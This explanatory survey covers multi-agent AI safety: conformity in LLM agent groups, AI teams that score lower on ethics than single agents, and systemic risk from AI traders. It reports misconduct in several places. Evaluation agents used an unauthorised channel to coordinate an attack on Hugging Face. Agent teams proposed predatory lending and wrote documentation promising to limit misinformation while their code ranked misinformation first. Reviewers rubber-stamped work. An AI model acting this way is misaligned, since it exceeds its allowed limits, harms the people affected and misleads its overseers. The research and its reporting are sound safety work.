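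Crises are rare, so Acharya and colleagues estimate a bank's contribution from how much it has borrowed relative to its capital and from its average share return on the worst 5% of days for the market, about 13 days a year. Together, these measures had significant power to explain which firms did badly in the crisis of 2007–2009. The volatility of a firm's own shares and its losses on its own worst days explained little.

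To set this tax, the regulator has to know each firm's debts and capital, how closely its losses coincide with other firms' losses, how likely a crisis is, and how much harm each unit of missing capital would do. Share prices help only with listed firms, and an ordinary bad day may be a poor guide to a crisis.

Past prices are even less useful for detecting shared flaws in AI traders. If thousands of agents would all believe the same fake headline, the flaw will not show in their returns until such a headline appears. The regulator would have to know which models and news feeds firms use, or test the models on the same scenarios, as did Ross and colleagues, who call for regular checks of correlation across populations of models. A charge based on such tests could make a firm willing to pay for a different model or news source, though it could not correct a trader's false belief. Without a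 charge, they point out, each firm has a reason to use the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with more variety.

Pedersen lists two alternatives to a fee: requiring more capital from firms that contribute more to systemic risk, or making them insure against systemic losses. *Reduction of Systemic Risk by Means of Pigouvian Taxation* objects that raising capital requirements can be very expensive during a crisis. It also opposes taxing every transaction between banks, because this would discourage even transactions that make the system safer.

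### What financial authorities have said

Most of the information needed for such charges is missing. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its report to the G20, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), suggests indicators that authorities could use to track AI and examines firms' reliance on a few suppliers. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB as finding market correlations "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because of limited data. In a presentation that November, Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, said existing rules covered many of the risks from AI but more work was needed because of gaps in the data.

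In December 2025, a scientific committee advising the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, published a report on AI and systemic risk. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models in April 2026. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. They contrast this with a briefing from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from others. That responsibility gives a firm a reason to check its own agent, but not to find out whether its competitors' agents would make the same mistake.

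Concern about correlated trading became more public in mid-2026. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents. By September, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade.

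The most specific proposal comes from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They extend the variance floor to extreme losses, proving that if every agent uses the same underlying model, adding agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in that model. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot undo an irreversible loss. This conclusion assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time, and their numbers are illustrative. In their economic model, firms that can pass harm to one another also spend too little on prevention, and this underspending grows with how far the harm can spread.

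Limiting each model's share of the market would reduce the damage from a fault in one model, such as Claude 3.5's confusion over colours. It would help less when a fake headline misleads models from several companies. For that kind of error, regulators would also need to limit dependence on shared news sources, or require controls that work even when every model is wrong.

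## Groups of language models that were aligned one at a time

Developers train language models to behave well, such as by refusing illegal requests and treating people fairly, but they mostly train them one model at a time. According to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), the great majority of alignment research concerns a single model dealing with a human user. Two experiments from 2026 found that a group of models trained this way may behave worse than its members do alone.

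### Fifty agents and two opinions

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents give up a position when most others hold the opposite one. The researchers gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked which it would support. The agent had no memory and could reply only with its choice, so agents could not persuade each other with arguments. The prompt did not tell it to agree with the others. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

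In this study, the aligned position is only the model's default, the one a group moves to when it starts evenly split. A group is misaligned if it settles on the other position. The pairs of positions include cats and dogs as well as political questions on which people disagree, so a misaligned group is not necessarily harmful. The researchers measured the default while showing agents the opinions of others, so it may differ from what an agent would answer alone.

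One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, always settled on self-identification when the agents started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, the runs split between the two opinions. When 90% did, nearly every run stayed with biological sex classification. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B also always returned to their default opinion on the gender question.

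### A formula borrowed from magnets

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the split it sees. Let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

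where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its bias towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others while an outside field pulls on them all.

A large group stops changing when its agents choose each opinion as often as the group already holds it, which means that

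*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, but if 90% of the others hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 8% of the time. The group can settle with about 99% of agents on the first opinion or about 94% on the second. The tipping point between these outcomes is about 72% of agents holding the second opinion.

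The misaligned state can last only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, and an agent exactly at the limit chooses the first opinion 74% of the time when it sees an even split. Moving each agent's preference from 69% to just over 74% would therefore be enough to remove the trap.

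More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula on 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the wrong side. The limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed misaligned from those on which they recovered.

Temporarily adding stubborn agents, which never change their position, can have a lasting effect on a group. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, the group switched and did not switch back after they removed the 35. On energy, a group recovered even after the researchers had added 225 stubborn agents. For some pairs, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group is enough to make it switch.

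The S-shaped curve appeared with all five versions of the prompt the researchers tried, although the wording could move a particular pair across the limit. They turned the models' reasoning off or to a minimum where possible, and agents that reason or exchange arguments might conform less. Still, something similar happened in 2026, when agents in OpenAI evaluations attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a shared message board. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes another that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and declined.

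Adding well-behaved agents does not always improve a group's behaviour. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found that giving alignment instructions to a larger share of agents improved group behaviour in English but worsened it in Japanese. The Japanese effect appeared only with Llama.

### The same model alone and in an organisation

Agents that work together can fail without any pressure to conform. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks either to one Claude model or to a team of its copies with different roles. For ten of the tasks, AI graders scored ethics with a checklist adapted from Claude's constitution, a public document that sets out how Claude models should behave and that Anthropic trains them to follow.

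These ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on US federal enforcement cases. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who kept refinancing or paid late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. Its response scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of copies proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. The team's response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

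Across the ten tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. This was partly because single agents refused more often and refusals scored well, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams' better business scores partly reflect the same difference, since the business graders marked down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one.

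In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views without spreading misinformation. The researchers had given false articles more views on average. In one run, a team member wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% for a single agent.

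Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, which nobody had assigned to them. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

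With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on most tasks but not on the news task. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics and how much higher they scored on business, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sepsis task was to decide which hospital patients to treat on a limited budget.

| Task | Ethics loss, Opus 4.1 | Ethics loss, Opus 4.5 | Business gain, Opus 4.1 | Business gain, Opus 4.5 |
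|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found no clear trend with capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Letting agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety problems in the whole system, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they came across. Two measures restored the behaviour of a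 single agent: making an agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements.

### Does alignment compose?

Großmann uses the conformity and organisation experiments to argue that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned models may not itself be aligned. If aligning a model is supposed to make it safe to deploy, its alignment has to hold when it interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs separate alignment, then aligning each model did not guarantee that safety. Aligning the group leaves the same problem at a larger scale, because the group will then interact with people, institutions and changing incentives.

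Agents can also conflict because they serve different owners. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents arrange medical aid after an earthquake. A charity's agent sends aid where the need is greatest, a government's agent prioritizes that country's citizens, and a logistics company's agent keeps costs down. Even if each agent served its owner faithfully, the aid could still go to the wrong people.

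One reply is that developers never trained these agents for group settings. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says that developers often coordinate agents by assigning them fixed roles, and predicts that this will change. There is some evidence that training for group settings works. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a model trained by negotiating with a frozen copy of itself became much better at resolving conflicts and stayed about as well aligned as a model trained alone.

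This reply supports part of Großmann's argument, since extra training for groups would be unnecessary if alignment carried over to them. But it also suggests that such training is possible. Shen and colleagues make a weaker claim, that alignment does not compose "by default", and allow that organisations could be designed to preserve ethical constraints.

The experiments show that the objectives and training in use failed in some groups, but they do not rule out every individual objective, whereas the proof about doing exactly one of each rules out every Markov reward. Großmann concedes that no study established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The results even suggest individual dispositions that would work better. In the conformity formula, a stronger bias removes the misaligned state, and in the teams, giving one agent a different job was enough. However,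 an agent with the stronger bias will resist a correct majority as well as a mistaken one.

### Farmers that refuse selfish partners

Chassang asks which dispositions could keep a whole population aligned even when good behaviour is a competitive disadvantage. In the model, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each farm meets a random farm that grows the other crop, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and farms that invest more are more likely to take over the empty places and pass on their principles. Generous farms therefore grow more slowly than the selfish farms they trade with.

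Farms that share with humans and trade with anyone soon lose out to selfish farms. Refusing to trade with selfish farms helps, but only while farms keep refusing. When every farm shares, a farm loses nothing by dropping its rule against trading with selfish farms. Once enough farms drop the rule, selfish farms can find partners again.

Chassang's solution is the norm enforcer, a farm that shares its beer and refuses to partner with any farm that doesn't hold all of its principles, including this rule of refusal. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and a fraction *u* of farms is selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer, so it invests *u* on average. A norm enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half its beer, so it invests (1 − *u*)/2 on average. Norm enforcers grow faster as long as *u* is below one-third.

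However, if farms' principles keep changing at random, selfish farms will eventually exceed one-third and take over. Norm enforcers would then need to exceed two-thirds to recover. Chassang proves that when changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, selfish farms dominate in the long run. Ten farms would all be norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

A pragmatic norm enforcer avoids this by adapting to how common its own type is. In a minority, it trades with everyone and gives humans nothing, so it grows as fast as a selfish farm. It refuses to trade with other types only once its own type makes up at least half the population. If it will eventually give away half its beer, it starts sharing only when its type reaches at least two-thirds of the population. At that point, the trades that selfish farms miss offset what it gives away, so it is never at a disadvantage. Chassang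 proves that if these are the only two types and changes are rare, the population spends at least half its time in the state where every farm is pragmatic and shares.

Chassang also ran the game with 100 farms controlled by GPT-6 Luna. Each farm had a short constitution, which its trading partner could read and which the model revised after every round. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 rounds. Every run began with a rule to give humans half or more of the beer, at least when the partner also promised to share.

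| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Total produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Share and refuse selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

The pragmatic constitution did best for humans, but sharing still declined over time. Chassang suggests that the proof was too optimistic because it treated changes in both directions as equally likely, when there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

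The solution also requires each agent to turn down profitable trades, know roughly how common its own type is, and be able to check its partners' principles. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, but as Chassang points out, it is harder to verify that an agent applies its constitution to every important decision. Production must also stay spread over many agents, since an agent that doesn't need partners loses nothing when they refuse to trade. Testing agents separately could lead a developer to reject the right one, because a pragmatic norm enforcer placed among selfish farms would give humans nothing.

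## Stating requirements for the whole population

In most of the cases so far, a designer started with a group outcome and looked for individual rewards that would produce it. The designer can also state the requirement for the group directly, in a language for counting agents or comparing runs of a system. Getting the agents to meet it is then a separate problem.

### Counting agents

Suppose 100 agents each take the north or the south road every day, and the designer wants at most 60 of them on the same road at all times. Linear temporal logic can state that a particular robot eventually reaches the depot, but it has no convenient way to count robots. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, add the statement [*φ*, *m*], which is true when at least *m* agents satisfy the condition *φ*. If □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and",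 the designer's requirement is

□¬[north, 61] ∧ □¬[south, 61].

In words, neither the north road nor the south road ever has 61 or more agents. Since every agent takes one of the two roads, this is the same as each road always having at least 40.

The formula does not specify which agents go where. To state in ordinary temporal logic that at least 40 agents stay off the north road, the designer would have to list all of the about 1.4 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 40 agents.

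The position of the brackets changes what a formula requires. Let □◇ mean "again and again, forever". Then □◇[north, 40] requires 40 agents to be on the north road at the same time, again and again. The formula [□◇north, 40] requires at least 40 agents to keep returning to the north road, but not necessarily at the same time. If the north road is the better one, the designer can add [□◇north, 100] so that every agent keeps getting a turn, though this formula doesn't limit the wait between turns.

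A policy that does well on average can still break the cap. If each agent tosses a fair coin, the average is 50 on each road, but more than 60 end up on the same road on about 3.5% of days. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one violation is about 97%. Agents that randomise separately can't meet the requirement "at all times", so something has to link their choices.

Sahin and colleagues use a central planner that turns the formula and the robots' possible movements into an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. For each robot and time step, one unknown is 1 if the robot satisfies *φ* and 0 if it doesn't, so the planner can count robots by adding these up. The solution gives every robot a path that ends in a loop, so a finite plan can cover an endless run. If any set of paths satisfies the formula, the planner can find one by searching plans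 that are long enough.

In the main example, ten robots respond to an emergency on a grid of 100 cells. At most two may be on a fragile bridge at once, every robot must keep returning to a charging station, and at least half must repeatedly gather in each of two neighbourhoods. The first plan worked only with perfect timing. One neighbourhood was empty for a single step, as the formula required, so one late robot could have broken the plan. A second plan allowed robots to be up to two steps out of sync with each other, but took about 35 times as long to compute. Real ground robots then carried out the second plan without communicating.

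Planning is much faster if the robots are interchangeable and the formula depends only on how many are in each place. The planner can then track those numbers instead of individual robots, as in mean-field control. With this method, the solution time barely changed between 10 and 500 robots. The general method took 21 times as long for 50 robots as for 10, and failed to finish for 500.

### Comparing one run with another

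Suppose Ana asks an assistant for help on Monday and waits 2 minutes, and Ben makes the same request on Tuesday and waits 20. Both waits meet a rule that everyone gets an answer within half an hour. The unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the two runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such comparisons for computer security. An ordinary property holds or fails for each run of a system separately, while a hyperproperty holds or fails for the whole set of runs the system can produce. For example, "the mean response time in each run is at most one second" is an ordinary property, but "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty. A run with a mean of three seconds may be acceptable under the second rule if such runs are rare.

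One of their security rules requires that if two runs look the same at the start to a user without clearance, they keep looking the same to that user. The same form can express similar treatment for similar users:

for all runs *π* and *π*′, if the users' requests are similar, their waits differ by at most 5 minutes.

HyperLTL is a logic for writing such rules. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), it adds the phrases "for all runs" and "for some run" to linear temporal logic. An example in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) requires two runs to have the same visible outputs for as long as they have the same visible inputs. To apply such a rule to users, the designer still has to define "similar", as in Dwork and Ilvento's individual fairness. If the system makes random choices, the rule has to compare users' chances instead of single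 waits.

An update that only removes possible runs can still make a hyperproperty fail. Suppose a dispatcher may give the faster road to either A or B, and the requirement is that each of them gets it in some run. An engineer then simplifies the dispatcher so that A always gets the faster road. Every run of the new version was possible before, so any ordinary property that held still holds, but the requirement fails because B never gets the faster road. Removing runs can't break the rule about waits, because it can't create a new pair of similar users with different waits.

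A hyperproperty can also cover several systems. Clarkson and Schneider suggest treating them as one system, so a regulator could require that three employers' screening tools never all reject the same qualified applicant.

### Training agents to satisfy a formula

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL formulas to train agents, with one run for each agent. On the two roads, a designer might write "for every road A may take and every road B may take, the roads differ". This is false if each robot may use either road, because the possible choices include every combination, including both robots going north. The designer can instead write "for every road A may take, there is a road for B that differs". B satisfies this by taking whichever road A did not. Logicians call such a rule a Skolem function, and the training has to find one.

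To turn a formula into a reward, Hsu and colleagues replace true and false with a score for how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. For the road cap, the score on a given day would be 60 minus the number of agents on the busier road. "Always" takes the lowest score so far, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. If the busier road carries 52, 58 and 63 agents on three days, the daily scores are 8, 2 and −3, and the score for "always" is −3, which later good days can't raise. A reward based on this score depends on history, so the limits that Abel and colleagues proved for Markov rewards don't apply to it.

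In one test, two robots had to reach their goals in a grid world without colliding. The researchers compared their method with a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. The table gives averages from ten training runs.

| Map | Steps with shield | Steps with HypRL | Collisions with shield | Collisions with HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0 | 0.53 |
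| SUNY | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0 | 0 |

The formula-based reward gave much shorter routes on three maps, but it did not always prevent collisions. On the ISR and Pentagon maps, the same learning algorithm without the formula or the shield averaged 0.19 and 0.28 collisions, slightly fewer than HypRL, although the differences are within the margin of error.

HypRL assumes that the agents can see everything. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents together with full information, then has each one act on its own observations. If agent B's rule depends on agent A's path, a neural network learns to predict that path from what B can see.

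Tests of the method covered 18 scenarios involving battles or wildfires. On one of the hardest battle maps, a formula encouraged the agents to hold a narrow passage and attack from there. Their median win rate reached about 60%, compared with less than 5% for the same algorithm with a standard reward. On another map, the formula-trained agents did only about as well as the standard ones. The formula for the hard map already contained a good tactic, so part of the gain probably came from the people who wrote it. Win rate also doesn't measure whether the agents satisfied the formula.

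The method's proof of optimality assumes that if each agent chooses its own highest-scoring action, the agents together make the best joint choice. This is a problem for the two roads, because Fu and colleagues proved that separate scores of this kind cannot represent the game of choosing different actions.

### Slowing down before the limit

A designer can also keep the agents' existing policy and correct it only when the group approaches a limit. Engineers do this for single machines with control barrier functions, which measure how far the machine is from breaking a safety rule. *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Wu Fung and Nurbekyan, 2024) extends the method to a population distribution.

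Suppose the share of a large drone swarm in one zone, *x*, must stay at or below 0.6. The remaining room is *H* = 0.6 − *x*. The filter requires that *H* never shrink faster than a rate proportional to *H* itself:

d*H*/d*t* ≥ −*kH*, which means d*x*/d*t* ≤ *k*(0.6 − *x*).

If *k* is 1 per hour and half the drones are in the zone, the share can rise by at most 10 percentage points per hour. At 58% it can rise by at most 2 points per hour, and at 60% it cannot rise at all. A swarm that starts within the limit therefore stays within it. The filter changes the planned movements only if they would break the rule, and then it replaces them with the closest movements that satisfy it.

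The mean-field version is faster than separate rules for each pair of agents because it needs only one constraint on the whole distribution, while a swarm of 200 has 19,900 pairs. Wu Fung and Nurbekyan simulated up to 200 agents that had to keep away from an approaching object or follow a moving target. They did not test a cap on crowding like the one above.

Their guarantee applies to a distribution that changes smoothly. With 100 drones, each arrival raises the share by a whole percentage point, so a designer would need to leave a margin below a hard cap. A rule about the whole distribution also may not protect every drone, because the swarm as a whole may be far enough from the object while one drone is about to hit it.

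### Who has to watch and who has to obey

Counting formulas, hyperproperties and barrier functions can all express group requirements that no sum of separate individual scores can. A requirement still has to be turned into behaviour, and the methods for doing this need different kinds of access to the agents.

| Method | Who must observe what | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Central plan | The planner knows the map and every starting position | Every agent follows its assigned path |
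| Joint training | The trainer sees all the agents' paths during training | Every owner accepts the trained policy |
| Filter on actions | A monitor measures the distribution as it changes | Every agent accepts corrections |
| Tolls and taxes | The designer sees the actions it charges for, and past actions if the tax depends on history | Agents must pay, but choose for themselves |
| Shared signals | Agents see a common signal or private advice | Nobody, if following the signal is an equilibrium |

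A company that owns all 100 agents on the two roads can use any of these methods, but it doesn't always need to own them all. A company with 40 agents can keep both roads within the cap by itself if it sees what the other 60 have chosen, because even if they all go north, it can send its own agents south. With 39 agents it can't guarantee this, since the other 61 might all take the same road.

### Equal budgets and common prices

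When agents have many different owners, the rule can belong to an institution that all of them use, such as a marketplace. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency and bids for shared resources such as computing power, access to data or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by an envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

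Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and there are ten priority slots and ten hours of computing for sale. Ana mostly wants slots and Ben mostly wants computing. If slots and hours cost 10 credits each, Ana buys all the slots and Ben buys all the computing. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle for the same 100 credits.

That reasoning needs equal prices as well as equal budgets. Suppose instead that both want computing, and Ana's agent bids better and pays 8 credits an hour while Ben's pays 12. If each spends 48 credits, Ana gets six of the ten hours and Ben gets four, so Ben envies Ana. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or make better use of what they buy. Claude Opus's better deals in Anthropic's market suggest this concern is realistic. A single posted price for everyone would remove the bidding advantage,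 but more capable agents could still make better use of what they buy.

The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, so Tomašev and colleagues say it would need other mechanisms alongside it. Rich users could undo the equal budgets by buying more credits with ordinary money, so the designers would have to control that exchange.

The evidence on other market rules is better. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder with computer traders that bid at random. These traders achieved nearly the same efficiency as human traders, but only when a rule barred them from making loss-making trades. They had no skill with or without the rule, so the rule caused the difference.

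Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an item, and either value might be higher, no rule can do all of the following without a subsidy: complete every worthwhile trade, make honesty each trader's best strategy and leave nobody worse off for taking part. McAfee's mechanism meets the other conditions by sometimes giving up a worthwhile trade. Suppose three buyers would pay 90, 70 and 50, and three sellers would accept 20, 40 and 45. All three possible trades are worthwhile, but the mechanism cancels the least valuable one, worth 5, and uses its bids as prices. The two remaining buyers each pay 50 and the two remaining sellers each receive 45. None of them can get a better price by lying.

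Another rule is the frequent batch auction. The market collects orders over a short interval and settles them together at one price, so an agent gains nothing by being a microsecond faster. However, no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, prices became more efficient for small and medium-sized companies. But fast traders received a disproportionate share of the gains, while private investors' losses on smaller companies' shares grew. A designer therefore has to weigh accurate prices against equal access.

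Aldridge argues that AI agents now have standard protocols for using tools, making payments and proving their identity, but none for deciding who gets a scarce resource. The survey suggests a matching rule in which agents report how much they care about a few features, such as price or delivery time, instead of ranking every option. The rule's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, but Aldridge says designers can check for failures in advance.

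### Who sets the rule

Online platforms often decide which agents may take part. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) notes that US law and terms of service give platforms wide freedom to block agents, often in secret. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a standard requiring agents to have permission from both the user and the platform.

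Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents would have to identify themselves and their purpose, and platforms would have to publish their rules for agents. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means available.

These principles concern each user's right to use an agent, while crowding depends on how many users do so at once. A million agents might each have permission and still overload a booking site. A published limit on total agent traffic would fit the principles better than a ban on agents. However, a platform that both measures the harm and sets the limit could exaggerate the harm to protect its own business.

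*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) considers institutions whose members are mostly agents. Its main example is a scientific journal. Agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them, so each operator would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend credits to submit its own. If a paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, an operator that submits ten papers has to provide 30 reviews. Reviews then keep up with submissions, although no agent has that balance as its goal.

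The obvious ways to cheat are to write 30 worthless reviews or to agree with another operator to approve each other's papers. Törnberg suggests having the reviews themselves reviewed, choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each reviewer's judgment before they see anyone else's. Editors would keep their authority only while they performed well, and authors could appeal. But Törnberg warns that judging editors by past performance may encourage conformity and concentrate power among established editors. The credits may also keep newcomers out.

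Törnberg designed and runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, but reports no results from it. The paper proposes an experiment that would give different rules to populations with the same models, tasks and resources, then compare what they do. For example, some groups might have to review to publish, while others review voluntarily. Researchers should also test rules in combination, because two rules that work separately may undermine each other.

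### Testing a population against its requirement

A tester can check a single requirement the same way, by running a whole group and measuring the quantity in the requirement, such as the largest number of agents on one road each day. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal that 47 of 50 copies take the same road.

Group size can change the result even if the agents' policy stays the same. If agents choose between two roads by tossing fair coins, more than 60% of them take the same road on 34% of days with 10 agents, on 3.5% of days with 100, and practically never with 1,000. But a larger group makes crowding less likely only when agents choose independently. Copies that all respond alike to the same message will overload a road whatever the size of the group.

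Short tests can miss rare failures. A group of 100 coin-tossers has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 30 days without breaking the cap. Even 100 days without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3% of days. Both figures assume days are independent. They often aren't when agents remember the past, so the tester should repeat the whole run many times.

The mix of agents matters too. In Ezaki and colleagues' mixed groups of people and AI agents, the average trip became noticeably longer only when 15 of the 20 drivers were agents, so a tester who stopped at ten would have missed the problem. Starting some groups in a bad state also helps, because a group may never leave a state that it would not have reached by itself. De Marzo and colleagues did this by putting 95% of agents on the wrong side.

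To test whether a system treats similar users similarly, a tester can run the same population twice and have two similar users swap places in the second run. If Ana waits 2 minutes and then 20, while Ben waits 20 and then 2, the difference came from their places in the system. If Ana waits 2 minutes both times and Ben waits 20, the system is treating them differently. If the system makes random choices, the tester needs many such pairs of runs.

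Testers also have to look for behaviour the rules did not cover. According to Törnberg, the roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Törnberg therefore recommends measuring what a group achieves separately from whether it stays within its limits. Such tests can show whether agents follow a requirement, but not whether the requirement is legitimate.

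Finally, the results should include how burdens fall on different agents or users over the whole test. Suppose that each day 60 of the 100 agents take the north road and 40 take the south, with the same travel times as in Ezaki and colleagues' game. The north road takes 68 minutes and the south road 52, so no matter which agents take which road, the average trip takes 61.6 minutes and the group never breaks the cap. If the agents rotate evenly, each one averages 61.6 minutes. If the same 60 always go north, they spend 16 minutes longer on every trip than the other 40.
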